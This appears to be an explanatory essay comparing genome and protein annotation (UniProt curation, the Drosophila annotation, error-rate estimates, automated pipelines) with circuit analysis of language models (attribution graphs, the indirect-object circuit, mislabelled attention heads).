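# Automating the analysis of neural network circuits: lessons from genome annotation

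## What annotation means for a genome and for a neural network

Genome annotation means finding the genes in an organism's DNA and recording what they do. Biologists first did this by hand and now leave most of it to software. Circuit analysis is much younger. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers identify the parts of a trained network, describe in words what each part does, and trace how the parts work together. They have also started using software to write the descriptions.

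Neither a genome nor a neural network comes with a list of its parts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compares the training of a language model with evolution because both are fairly simple procedures that produce intricate mechanisms, which researchers then have to work out.

### From DNA sequence to function

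DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, T, C and G. Sequencing a genome means reading those letters in order, but biologists can learn very little from the sequence alone. *Review on the Computational Genome Annotation of Sequences Obtained by Next-Generation Sequencing* (Ejigu and Jung, 2020) defines a gene as "a sequence region necessary for generating functional products". The product a cell makes from a gene is usually a protein, and sometimes an RNA molecule with its own function. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and according to *Gene* (2026), a reference page of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, only 1.5% of the genome encodes them.

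A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the order of letters in the gene determines the order of the amino acids. Many proteins are enzymes, which are catalysts that each speed up a particular chemical reaction. Naming that reaction is about as concrete as a description of function gets in biology.

The human gene BLVRB encodes a flavin reductase, an enzyme that passes electrons to flavins, a family of small molecules related to vitamin B2. Annotating BLVRB takes two kinds of work. Structural annotation establishes where the gene begins and ends, and which stretches inside it go into the protein (the exons) and which the cell cuts out (the introns). About 99% of introns in sequenced genomes begin with GT and end with AG, so gene-finding programs look for those pairs. Functional annotation states what the protein does, and no such sequence rule exists for that. The direct way to find out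 is an assay, a laboratory test of whether the protein performs a given function.

*UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the annotation of the enzyme BLVRB changed in UniProt, the main public protein database. Biologists already knew that BLVRB helps break down heme, the iron-bearing part of hemoglobin, in the fetal liver. A new publication then showed that it also attaches nitric oxide groups to certain other proteins, including two involved in the cell's insulin signalling, and that this inhibits the signalling. UniProt's curators, experts who weigh the evidence for an entry item by item, read the publication and added the new reactions. The earlier annotation was correct but incomplete, and a reader could not have told from the entry that anything was missing.

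Curators record such facts both in sentences and in fixed vocabularies that programs can search. The Gene Ontology, or GO, has standard terms for what a protein does at the molecular level, which larger biological process it serves, and where in the cell it sits. Rhea is a catalogue of biochemical reactions, and by late 2024 UniProt had linked 12,501 of them to more than 28 million protein records. Reactome, a database of human biology, uses the single reaction as its basic unit and groups reactions that feed into one another into pathways, such as the one that breaks down heme.

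Nobody has run an assay on most proteins, but biologists can compare their sequences with sequences they know more about. They usually use BLAST, which searches a database for the closest matches to a new sequence. As *Roadmap to the study of gene and protein phylogeny and evolution* explains, BLAST gives each match an E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance alone. A low E-value means chance is a poor explanation for the resemblance.

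Similar sequences do not prove that two proteins are related. Homology, or descent from a common ancestor, is a hypothesis that would explain the measured similarity. *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* stresses the distinction between homology and similarity, because separate ancestral genes can also converge on similar sequences under the same functional demands. In practice, researchers usually take strong similarity as good evidence of homology and overlook the distinction.

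Label transfer, the practice of giving an untested protein the function of a similar one, relies on a further assumption. As Ejigu and Jung state it, proteins that resemble each other and share an ancestor have kept the same function. If a newly sequenced fish has a protein very similar to BLVRB, a program might well label it a flavin reductase. That label is correct only if the resemblance comes from common descent and the enzyme has kept its function since the two lineages split. The same comparison can't show whether the fish protein also attaches nitric oxide to anything.

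Known sequences are stored in public databases. Each record contains a sequence and information about it, such as the species it came from and its annotations. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes databases by who is responsible for that information. GenBank, in the United States, and its European and Japanese partners are archives. They hold what researchers submit, and only the submitter can correct a record. They held about 4.6 billion sequences in June 2024, according to *DDBJ update in 2024*, a report from the Japanese partner. RefSeq selects some of those sequences and re-annotates them with its own software.

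UniProt's central database has two parts. Experts review every entry in Swiss-Prot, while automated systems annotate the entries in TrEMBL. UniProt (2026) counted 576,073 entries in Swiss-Prot in November 2026. The two parts together held about 200 million entries in January 2026, and *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) reports that UniProt planned to keep about 141 million of them after removing redundant sequences. With either total, experts have reviewed fewer than one entry in 200.

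### From neurons to circuits

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. It does this through many layers of arithmetic on a long list of numbers for each token position. Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and can draw on different earlier positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within a single position. They consist of simple units called neurons, each of which adds up its inputs with different weights and outputs a number called its activation. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

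Researchers mostly can't annotate a neural network by writing down one function for each neuron, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, attention heads are no better as units of annotation.

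Researchers therefore compute a new set of units, called features, and study those, mainly using sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers treat each one as a feature. A transcoder has much the same design but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It can therefore replace the layer, which lets researchers calculate how one feature acts on another.

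To label a feature, a researcher reads passages of text that activate it and looks for what they have in common. This tends to be easy for features near the model's input, which respond to particular words, and for features near its output, which push the model towards particular words. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper that accompanies the Anthropic study, reports that features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to describe.

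A capable model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Both routes give the same answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features and a version of the prompt that began with "Fact:".

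They began by computing an attribution graph, a map of the components that contributed to one output on one prompt. Its nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, along with the input tokens and the candidate outputs. Its edges carry numbers, and the arithmetic is simple. The edge from a source feature to a target feature has the strength

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of the source on this prompt and *w* is the weight of the connection between the two. The strengths of all the edges that arrive at a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. If a Texas feature had an activation of 5, say, and its connection to an Austin feature had a weight of 0.4, it would contribute 2 to the Austin feature's input.

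To get this simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, so the graph includes the information that attention carried between positions but not why attention carried it. The transcoder also reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly, and "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, make up the difference.

A short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges. Pruning the weak ones typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes remain. So researchers group features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode. In the Dallas graph, one supernode contains features to do with Texas, and another contains features that promote the answer "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues grouped the features by hand because the automated methods they tried were inadequate. In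 *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) later used a language model to do the grouping and recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts of this kind.

In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital". Both paths lead to "say Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the graph contains both the two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

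All of this describes the stand-in built from transcoders, and the real model might work differently. Researchers check this with interventions, in which they change the activity of some component in the original model and measure what happens to the output. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model stopped naming capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features while switching on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

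The Sacramento result is the most persuasive of these. The researchers settled their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect California's capital. The effects on other features deserve somewhat less weight because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, the method guarantees some of them. The researchers also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several laboratories, reports the same intermediate Texas step for Dallas, again alongside shortcuts, in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

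A circuit is the set of components, with their connections, that produces a given behaviour. An attribution graph is narrower, and the joint review likens it to an "execution trace", the record of a single run. The Dallas graph can show how the model reached Austin in that run, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general. Working that out requires comparing many graphs.

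### Proposed correspondences

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a neural network into decomposing it, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. Genome annotation has roughly similar stages. Structural annotation finds the parts, functional annotation describes them, and assays test the descriptions. Circuit analysis also has reference collections. The best known is Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it and explore attribution graphs.

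The pairs in the table are an analogy that still needs testing. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn against taking the comparison literally, because a cell is well defined and a feature, so far, is not. Genes may be a better comparison in this respect, since scientists have also long debated exactly what a gene is. But biologists can copy a label from one gene to another because they have a theory of common descent, and it is unclear whether neural networks have anything equivalent.

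| Genome | Language model | Proposed likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gene (BLVRB) | Feature (one active on mentions of Texas) | The unit that receives a description |
| Function term ("flavin reductase") | Label ("Texas") | The description itself |
| Pathway (the breakdown of heme) | Circuit (Dallas to Texas to Austin) | Several units that together produce a result |
| Laboratory assay (does the enzyme catalyse this reaction?) | Intervention (does swapping Texas for California change the answer?) | An experiment that can prove the description wrong |
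| Database (UniProt) | Feature catalogue (Neuronpedia) | The place where other people look descriptions up |

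## Annotation by hand and its own errors

Researchers usually judge labelling software by how well it matches labels that experts made by hand. Those labels take experts a lot of time to produce, and a fair proportion of them are wrong.

### Curating a protein

Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt, has relied on expert curators since 1986. Most are biologists or biochemists with PhDs and laboratory experience, according to *Expert curation in UniProtKB*, an account from the UniProt team. *Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases* lists their steps. A curator first merges records of the same gene from the same species and notes where the sequences disagree. The curator then runs programs that predict features of the protein from its sequence, and checks the results. Next, the curator finds the relevant papers, reads them in full and records their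 findings. The curator does the same for the protein's likely relatives, links every statement to its source, and passes the entry on for a final check.

Much of a curator's skill is in choosing which papers to read. *The UniProtKB guide to the human proteome* describes a revision of the entry for the human enzyme CYP4F2. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, listed 285 publications about the enzyme, and the curators used 15 of them, partly because papers on the same protein repeat each other so much.

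Papers can also be wrong. An early report credited the protein METTL14 with methyltransferase activity, the ability to attach methyl groups to other molecules. Later work cast doubt on this, and Bateman and colleagues describe how curators added a warning to the protein's entry. Without the warning, UniProt's automated systems might have assigned the same activity to related proteins in TrEMBL.

Annotation by hand is slow, and few people do it. *Bioinformatics on a national scale* describes a Swiss team of a few dozen curators who work with colleagues in Britain and the United States. Swiss-Prot held more than 550,000 entries in 2017 and has grown by less than 5% since. That count understates the curators' output, because they also spend time revising old entries. Meanwhile, PubMed gains more than 500,000 records a year.

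### Reviewing the genes of the fruit fly

Experts have also tried to annotate whole genomes by hand. In November 1999 more than 40 scientists met for two weeks to annotate the newly sequenced genome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, at what they called the Annotation Jamboree. Each scientist took charge of a protein family or a biological process. Adams, Celniker and colleagues published the result the following March in *The Genome Sequence of Drosophila melanogaster*.

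The scientists had to decide on gene models, the proposed boundaries and exons of each gene. They had two gene-finding programs, which disagreed. Genie predicted 13,189 genes and Genscan predicted 17,464. The scientists gave the most weight to matches with known proteins and with expressed sequence tags, short sequences copied from RNA that fly cells had made. They trusted Genie next and Genscan least.

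They ended up with 13,601 genes and reviewed more than 10,000 of them by hand, roughly 250 per scientist in two weeks. The annotations for the other 3,000 or so relied only on Genie's predictions.

Users soon reported errors in more than 1,000 genes. Another group searched the new annotation for 1,049 fly proteins that Swiss-Prot had recorded before 1999. Only 55% had a counterpart of the same length and nearly the same sequence. Misra, Crosby and colleagues (2002), in *Annotation of the Drosophila melanogaster euchromatic genome*, recount both findings and blame the errors mainly on computer predictions without RNA evidence, though they add that a large and varied group of people had worked in a hurry.

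Misra and colleagues then repeated the annotation. A small group of curators looked at every gene, following written rules. Each curator took a segment of 250,000 to 350,000 DNA letters at a time and annotated all the genes on it. One rule required a gene supported only by a program's prediction to encode at least 100 amino acids. When the rules didn't cover a case, the curators used their judgement and left a comment in the record.

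The number of genes hardly changed, but the structures of 85% of the transcripts (the RNA copies that each gene model predicts) and 45% of the predicted proteins did. The curators deleted 345 genes and added 802. They merged 1,351 old genes into 602 and split 322 others into 675. For example, the old gene CG6645 had five exons because Genie had joined two neighbouring genes. RNA evidence and similar fly proteins showed two genes with three exons each, one of which contained exons that both programs had missed.

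Many of the changes affected only the ends of transcripts, which do not encode protein, and the curators in 2002 also had a better genome sequence and about three times as many expressed sequence tags, so 85% should not be read as the jamboree's error rate. Still, the comparison shows that a stable gene count is little evidence that the individual genes are right. *Gene Model Annotations for Drosophila melanogaster* compares releases from 2010 and 2014 and finds the same pattern, with a net gain of only 110 protein-coding genes but a larger number of changes to individual genes.

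### Working out a circuit by hand

The best-known hand analysis of a language model concerns unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small completes this sentence with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

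Wang and colleagues mainly used a kind of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head had been contributing to it. They could also send the replacement to only one later component, which let them start at the answer and work backwards.

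Three heads directly raised the score of "Mary". At the last word, "to", they attended mostly to "Mary", and they raised the score of whichever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. Two more heads also attended to "Mary" but lowered its score, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

To find out why the name movers attended to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues patched heads in earlier layers. Patching four of them made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to "John". They called these four "S-inhibition heads" because the heads steer attention away from the subject, John.

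The S-inhibition heads depend in turn on heads that detect the repeated name. Three duplicate-token heads detect it directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect it in two steps. A previous-token head attends from each word to the one before it, so at "went" it records that the previous word was "John". At the second "John", an induction head matches that record and attends to "went", which again marks John as the name that has already appeared.

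The seventh class, the backup name movers, was unexpected. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" barely fell, because eight other heads took over. This is a problem for anyone who labels heads one at a time, because switching off a head can have little effect even if that head normally accounts for most of the behavior.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that analyses of this kind have typically taken several researchers a long time. Attribution graphs are quicker because software computes the graph and people only have to interpret it. Researchers often start at the output and follow the strong edges back. They group features into supernodes based on each feature's label, its neighbouring features and the prompt.

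Even so, Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take one person about six months to a year of full-time work. The hand-made groupings are also far from complete. In 15 hand-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison, people had grouped about 34 features on average, while a graph pruned to the level used in that comparison contains around 585.

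### How often curators are wrong

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, tried to measure the errors in annotations that curators had already approved. They used a March 2006 release of the Gene Ontology database, in which every annotation has an evidence code showing what kind of evidence supports it. The code ISS, "inferred by sequence similarity", means a curator gave a protein a term because its sequence resembled another protein's. Jones and colleagues treated ISS annotations separately from the others, most of which rested on experiments or published statements.

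They had no list of correct answers to check against. What they could measure was how well the annotations of similar proteins agreed. For each protein in their test set they used BLAST to find similar proteins, and scored each match by its precision:

*P* = *n*ₘ / *n*ₐ

Here *n*ₐ is the number of GO terms on the matching protein, and *n*ₘ is the number of those terms also on the test protein. They kept the best-scoring match for each protein. The average precision was 0.758 among annotations not based on similarity.

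Errors explain only part of the shortfall from 1, because similar proteins sometimes really do have different functions. So Jones and colleagues needed a ceiling, the precision they would have seen with no errors at all. They estimated it in two ways:

- They took the share of matches with at least one term in common, 0.882. This assumes that all those matches would have agreed completely if nobody had made a mistake.
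- They took the average precision of matches in which both proteins had UniProt annotations, 0.851. This assumes that UniProt's curators made no mistakes.

To turn the gap into an error rate, they deliberately corrupted the annotations. They replaced 2% of the terms with errors, then 4%, and so on up to 40%, repeating each level 100 times. Precision fell in a nearly straight line, by about 0.007 for each extra percentage point of errors. They then extended the line the other way, up to the ceiling, to see how many errors they would have to remove:

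*E* = (0.882 − 0.758) / 0.706 ≈ 18%

The lower ceiling gives an estimated error rate of 13%. For annotations based on similarity, both ceilings were about 0.44, the measured precision was 0.305, and the estimated error rate was 49%. For all curated annotations together, the estimate was 28% to 30%.

These figures are probably too high. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a curator who chose a slightly broader term than a colleague would add to the error rate. The extrapolation also inflates the result, because a planted error does damage only where the annotation was right. This makes the line flatter than it would be for a perfect database, and with a flatter line the same gap corresponds to more errors. Dividing the gap by the ceiling avoids this second problem. It gives 31% for annotations based on similarity, (0.442 − 0.305) / 0.442, and 11% to 14% for the others. Curators who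 relied on similarity were still wrong more than twice as often.

Jones and colleagues review earlier estimates of annotation error, which vary widely. Two studies of bacterial genomes found errors in 6.8% to 8% of curated protein and gene names. A study of five types of Swiss-Prot annotation found error rates of 33% to 43%. Another estimated that relying on similarity raises error rates by 5% to 40%. Much of the variation comes from what each study counted as an error, since wrong names are a narrower category than missing or imprecise terms. Jones and colleagues considered their own estimate of 28% to 30% fairly low compared with the Swiss-Prot figure.

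In *Clustering the annotation space of proteins*, Kunin and Ouzounis (2005) judged Swiss-Prot more favourably. They grouped its entries by the wording of their annotations and found that proteins with similar wording mostly had similar sequences too. One exception was a worm protein labelled as subunit H of a proton pump, a protein complex that moves hydrogen ions across membranes. It was 96 amino acids long, whereas the other H subunits had more than 400, and the worm already had two of those. The short protein belonged to a different family, M9.2, and its entry cited no publication. This kind of check can catch a protein that doesn't fit its label, but it will miss a mistake shared by a whole family of similar proteins, so annotations can be highly consistent and still contain quite a lot of errors.

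Circuit researchers have done much less checking of this sort. One label that has been re-tested comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), who analysed the same indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and called head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6) a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues were evaluating an automated agent for circuit analysis, and its experiments didn't consistently show the head attending to the previous token. So they tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

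That is still far more often than chance would produce in a passage of any length, so the label has some basis, but it presents a tendency as a rule. The head may also behave more regularly on the sentences used to label it, in which case "previous-token head" would accurately describe what it does on that task but be misleading about what it does in the model generally.

Haklay and colleagues found similar trouble when they re-tested a study that four of them had helped to write. The study analysed how LLaMA-7B, a larger model from Meta, keeps track of which object is in which box. It labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they retrieve the correct object. Using 500 prompts, the re-test checked whether each head attended most to the correct object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing its output made the correct answer more likely. Some of the 40 did not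 behave as value fetchers should.

These findings don't give an error rate for hand-labelled circuits. Haklay and colleagues examined these heads because the results of an automated analysis conflicted with the published labels, and heads chosen that way are more likely than most to be mislabelled.

### What experts choose to study

Any error rate also depends on which items experts have labelled, and they don't choose these at random. According to *eGenPub, a text mining system for extending computationally mapped bibliography*, UniProt concentrates on the most widely studied species and leaves some organisms without active curation even where experimental data exist. Its curators partly offset this bias by prioritising important papers on previously uncharacterised proteins, but they can only curate what other biologists have published.

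Those biologists concentrate on a minority of genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) predicted the number of publications on a human gene fairly accurately from a few of its chemical, physical and biological properties and what was known about related genes in laboratory animals. Importance to health was not the main influence on how much a gene was studied.

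Misra and colleagues credited specialists' reports with much of the accuracy of their fly genome annotation in three gene families, including 85 genes for a well-known group of enzymes and 61 for smell receptors. They expected to have missed genes that are active only briefly, at low levels or in tissues that nobody had sampled, because such genes leave little RNA evidence. The curators' own length rules also made them more likely to miss very short genes.

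Circuit analysis offers a much narrower choice. Haklay and colleagues needed published studies that both identified a circuit and described what its parts do, and they collected six, covering five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to supply | Model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The name that appears only once | GPT-2 small | 18 heads, without the backups |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
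| Greater-than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers |
| Acronyms | The last letter of "CEO" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| Coloured objects | The colour of an object named earlier | A larger GPT-2 | 27 heads |
| Entity tracking | The object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |

Every task in the table uses prompts built to a pattern, and a person can see how to get the answer before looking inside the model. Both features make it much easier to guess what the heads might be doing. Tasks such as summarising a document or deciding whether to refuse a request lack them, and the models people now use for those tasks are far larger than any in the table. If careful researchers mislabelled heads in these circuits, hand-made labels for more complicated behaviour will probably contain more mistakes.

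## Automated gene annotation and what it gained

Sequencing machines produce genomes far faster than curators can read about them, so biologists rely on pipelines, fixed sequences of programs that produce annotations without a person deciding each one. A typical pipeline finds the genes in the DNA, works out which protein each gene encodes, and assigns each protein a function. The evidence behind these steps varies a lot in quality.

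### Finding the genes

A gene-finding program can start with nothing but the DNA. Exons differ slightly from introns in their mix of letters, and a hidden Markov model, or HMM, uses such differences to guess where each exon begins and ends. The model treats every letter as the product of a state, such as "exon", "intron" or "between genes". Biologists can read the letters but not the states, hence "hidden". For a run of letters *x* and a proposed run of states *s*, the model gives the probability

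*P*(*x*, *s*) = ∏ *t*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ) × *e*(*s*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)

where *t* is the chance that one state follows another, *e* is the chance that a state produces a given letter, and ∏ means multiplying over all the letters. Both sets of chances come from genes that biologists already know. The program then looks for the run of states with the highest probability. It doesn't have to try them all, because at each letter it needs to remember only the best route to each state.

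If G and C make up 60% of the letters in exons and 40% in introns, each G or C multiplies the odds in favour of an exon by 1.5, and each A or T divides them by 1.5. A stretch of 60 letters with 36 Gs and Cs gives odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. But exons are rare, so the model also reduces the odds for entering and leaving one. If the chance of changing state is 1% at each letter, the two changes together divide the odds by about 9,800, and the program labels the stretch an intron. With 120 letters of the same composition, the odds before this division rise to about 16,800 to 1, and the program labels the stretch an exon. A simple model like this therefore misses short exons even when its statistics are exactly right.

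Real gene finders, including the Genie and Genscan programs from the fly genome project, use richer statistics. They account for the way DNA encodes amino acids three letters at a time, and they look for the GT and AG at the ends of introns. But they still predict genes only by their resemblance to known ones. A pseudogene, the broken remains of a gene, can have much the same statistics as a working gene.

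RNA provides better evidence. Researchers extract RNA from cells, sequence it in pieces and align the pieces with the genome. If one piece matches two stretches of DNA with a gap between them, the gap is probably an intron that the cell cut out of the RNA. A match shows that the cell copied the gene, but not that it made a protein from the copy. The method also misses genes that were inactive in the sampled tissue.

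Known proteins can fill some of the gaps. A program searches the new genome for stretches that would encode something similar to a protein from another species. The reasoning is that a sequence both species have kept since they separated probably does something useful. The search won't find a gene whose relatives are all unknown.

Pipelines combine these kinds of evidence. According to Goudey and colleagues, they typically look for similarity to known proteins and protein families first, and use prediction from the DNA alone where that fails. Ensembl, a European genome annotation project, builds its gene models mainly from aligned RNA and proteins and prefers evidence from the species itself. Its newest website covers more than 4,200 genomes. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs GenBank and RefSeq, annotates animals and plants with a program called Gnomon.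 Gnomon joins overlapping alignments into gene models and uses an HMM to complete any that are incomplete, so a single model can combine aligned evidence with prediction.

### Assigning a function

Translating a gene into its protein is mechanical, but working out what the protein does isn't. The simplest method is to copy the function of the best match in a database. An enzyme's function is often given as an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code that runs from general to specific. In the number for lactate dehydrogenase, 1.1.1.27, the first three parts mean that the enzyme takes electrons from an alcohol group and passes them to the carrier molecule NAD or NADP. The 27 identifies its particular reaction, the conversion of lactate to pyruvate.

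In *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications*, Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues (2005) tested the best-match method on 28,088 enzymes with known EC numbers. They hid each enzyme's number in turn and assigned the enzyme the number of its best match among the others. This gave the wrong number for only 126 enzymes (0.45%). Choosing the EC class with the most matches instead produced 2,156 errors.

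The 0.45% figure makes the method look better than it is, because every protein in the test was an enzyme with a recognisable relative in the collection, and Levy and colleagues took the existing numbers as correct. A protein from a new genome might have a function that nobody has recorded, but it will usually still have a best match.

Levy and colleagues also found a way to flag doubtful cases. For each enzyme and EC class, they looked at ten other enzymes that resembled the class about equally well and counted how many belonged to it. If all ten did, they gave the enzyme a probability of 1 for that class. About 91% of the enzymes had a probability of 1 for the class they were assigned, and 0.2% of those assignments were wrong. The error rate among the remaining enzymes was 9%. A pipeline could accept the first group and leave the second to curators.

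A more sensitive method compares the protein with a model of a whole protein family. To build one, researchers align the known members and record how often each amino acid appears at each position. A new protein's score is roughly

*S* = ∑ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is how often the protein's amino acid at position *i* appears there in the family, *q*ᵢ is how often that amino acid appears in proteins generally, and ∑ means adding up over all positions. Histidine makes up about 2% of amino acids. If 90% of the family has histidine at some position, a protein that also has it there gains log₂(0.9 / 0.02), or about 5.5 points. A position where the family varies freely contributes almost nothing. The evidence is therefore agreement at the positions that evolution has preserved, which tend to be the ones the protein needs in order to work.

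The InterPro database combines protein family models from several collections, including the well-known Pfam. In 2023 it covered 81.7% of UniProt and had predicted Gene Ontology terms for more than 145 million proteins, according to *InterPro 96.0 released*, a notice from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that maintains it. InterPro is still growing, and EMBL-EBI's *Release notes* (2026) list 2,835 new entries in June. However, coverage means only that a protein matches at least one model. A match doesn't always establish the protein's function, because some families have no known function and others have several.

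UniProt's curators deal with that by writing rules. *UniRule* (MacDougall, Volynkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that copies annotations from reviewed entries to unreviewed ones when a protein meets a set of conditions. One rule covers COG6, which belongs to a group of proteins that maintain the Golgi apparatus, where cells process and sort proteins. The rule applies to any protein that matches the COG6 family model, comes from a eukaryote (an organism whose cells have nuclei) and has no more than 900 amino acids. It assigns the protein a location, the Golgi membrane, and a description of its function, which is worded differently for fungi than for other eukaryotes.

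The length limit excludes 4% of the candidates and keeps the rule from contradicting other rules. Some rules also check particular amino acids. For these, the system aligns the new protein with a template and annotates features such as an active site only if the right amino acids are in the right places.

A curator can put a rule into use only if, for each annotation in it,

*TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) ≥ 0.95

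*TP* is the number of reviewed proteins that meet the conditions and already have the annotation, and *FP* is the number that meet the conditions but lack it. Curators can exclude individual cases from the count, usually because two entries have the same meaning but different wording.

MacDougall and colleagues checked 3,575 entries that UniRule had annotated shortly before curators reviewed them by hand between 2014 and 2019. The curators confirmed nearly all of the annotations. However, the same organisation wrote the rules and reviewed the entries, and reviewed proteins are better studied than most, so the rules may well be less accurate for other proteins.

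UniProt also has a program, ARBA, that learns human-readable rules from the reviewed entries instead of relying on curators to write them. Bateman and colleagues report that adding one new set of family models gave ARBA 9,141 more rules and nearly 120 million more predictions.

In 2022, more than 50 million UniProt entries still had no better name than "uncharacterised protein". Google researchers then built ProtNLM, a language model that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and writes a name for it. EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* reports that ProtNLM added more than 40 million annotations for proteins that the usual automatic systems couldn't annotate. Bateman and colleagues gave a figure of more than 28 million in 2024, perhaps because UniProt had since removed some of the entries or found other names for them.

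The researchers first trained ProtNLM on about 30 million unlabelled sequences and then on labelled ones. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), an interview with Andreea Gane of Google, describes the later stages. The labels were protein names from both the reviewed and unreviewed parts of UniProt, after the researchers had removed or tidied unsuitable ones. Some versions of the model also use the organism's name as input, which makes "capsid protein" (part of a virus's shell) a more likely prediction for a virus and a less likely one for anything else. UniProt combines the predictions of several models.

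The evidence behind a ProtNLM name is harder to inspect than that behind a rule. A reader who doubts a UniRule annotation can look up the rule, its conditions and the reviewed proteins it came from. ProtNLM provides a score that reflects the probability the model assigns to the name, and Gane warned that such models can produce plausible but wrong names. As a partial check, the Google team searches for the predicted name in the entries of related proteins. Earlier programs had generated some of the training names, so the model could have learned their mistakes.

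Later research gives some reason for caution about such models. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (2025) found that common benchmarks for describing proteins have data leakage, meaning that test information also appears in the training data. A method that retrieved existing information beat language models trained for the task. Li and Bromberg tested their own model, ProtTale, on 1,031 reviewed proteins that had no close relatives in its training data. Its predictions confidently matched the recorded function 26.5% of the time. Using a built-in reliability estimate to discard weak predictions raised the rate to 44.4% with a simple filter and to 90% with a continuous score. ProtNLM is a different model, but UniProt uses it mostly on proteins that are difficult in much the same way.

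Bateman and colleagues describe a less successful attempt to use machine learning. UniProt invited researchers to predict where proteins bind metals. About 17% of curated protein entries record these binding sites, but only 3% of unreviewed entries do. Several groups took part, and every group's predictions contained many false positives.

### Coverage, speed and consistency

UniProt (2026) counted about 350 unreviewed entries for every reviewed one in January 2026. By November, curators had increased the reviewed total by fewer than 1,500 entries. Even a reviewed entry may describe a protein that nobody has studied directly. For 67% of reviewed entries, UniProt lists homology as the evidence that the protein exists, while 21% have evidence from the protein itself.

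Automation has given a large share of the unreviewed entries at least some annotation. In early 2020 UniRule annotated 53 million of them, about 30%, using 6,496 rules. UniRule and ARBA together annotated around 112 million, or half, according to *Diverse Taxonomies for Diverse Chemistries*, an account of UniProt's coverage of natural products. Many of these entries are only partly annotated. MacDougall and colleagues divided the annotations into names, comments on topics such as function, sequence features, and keywords. Of the proteins UniRule annotated, 32% received all four kinds and 15% received only one.

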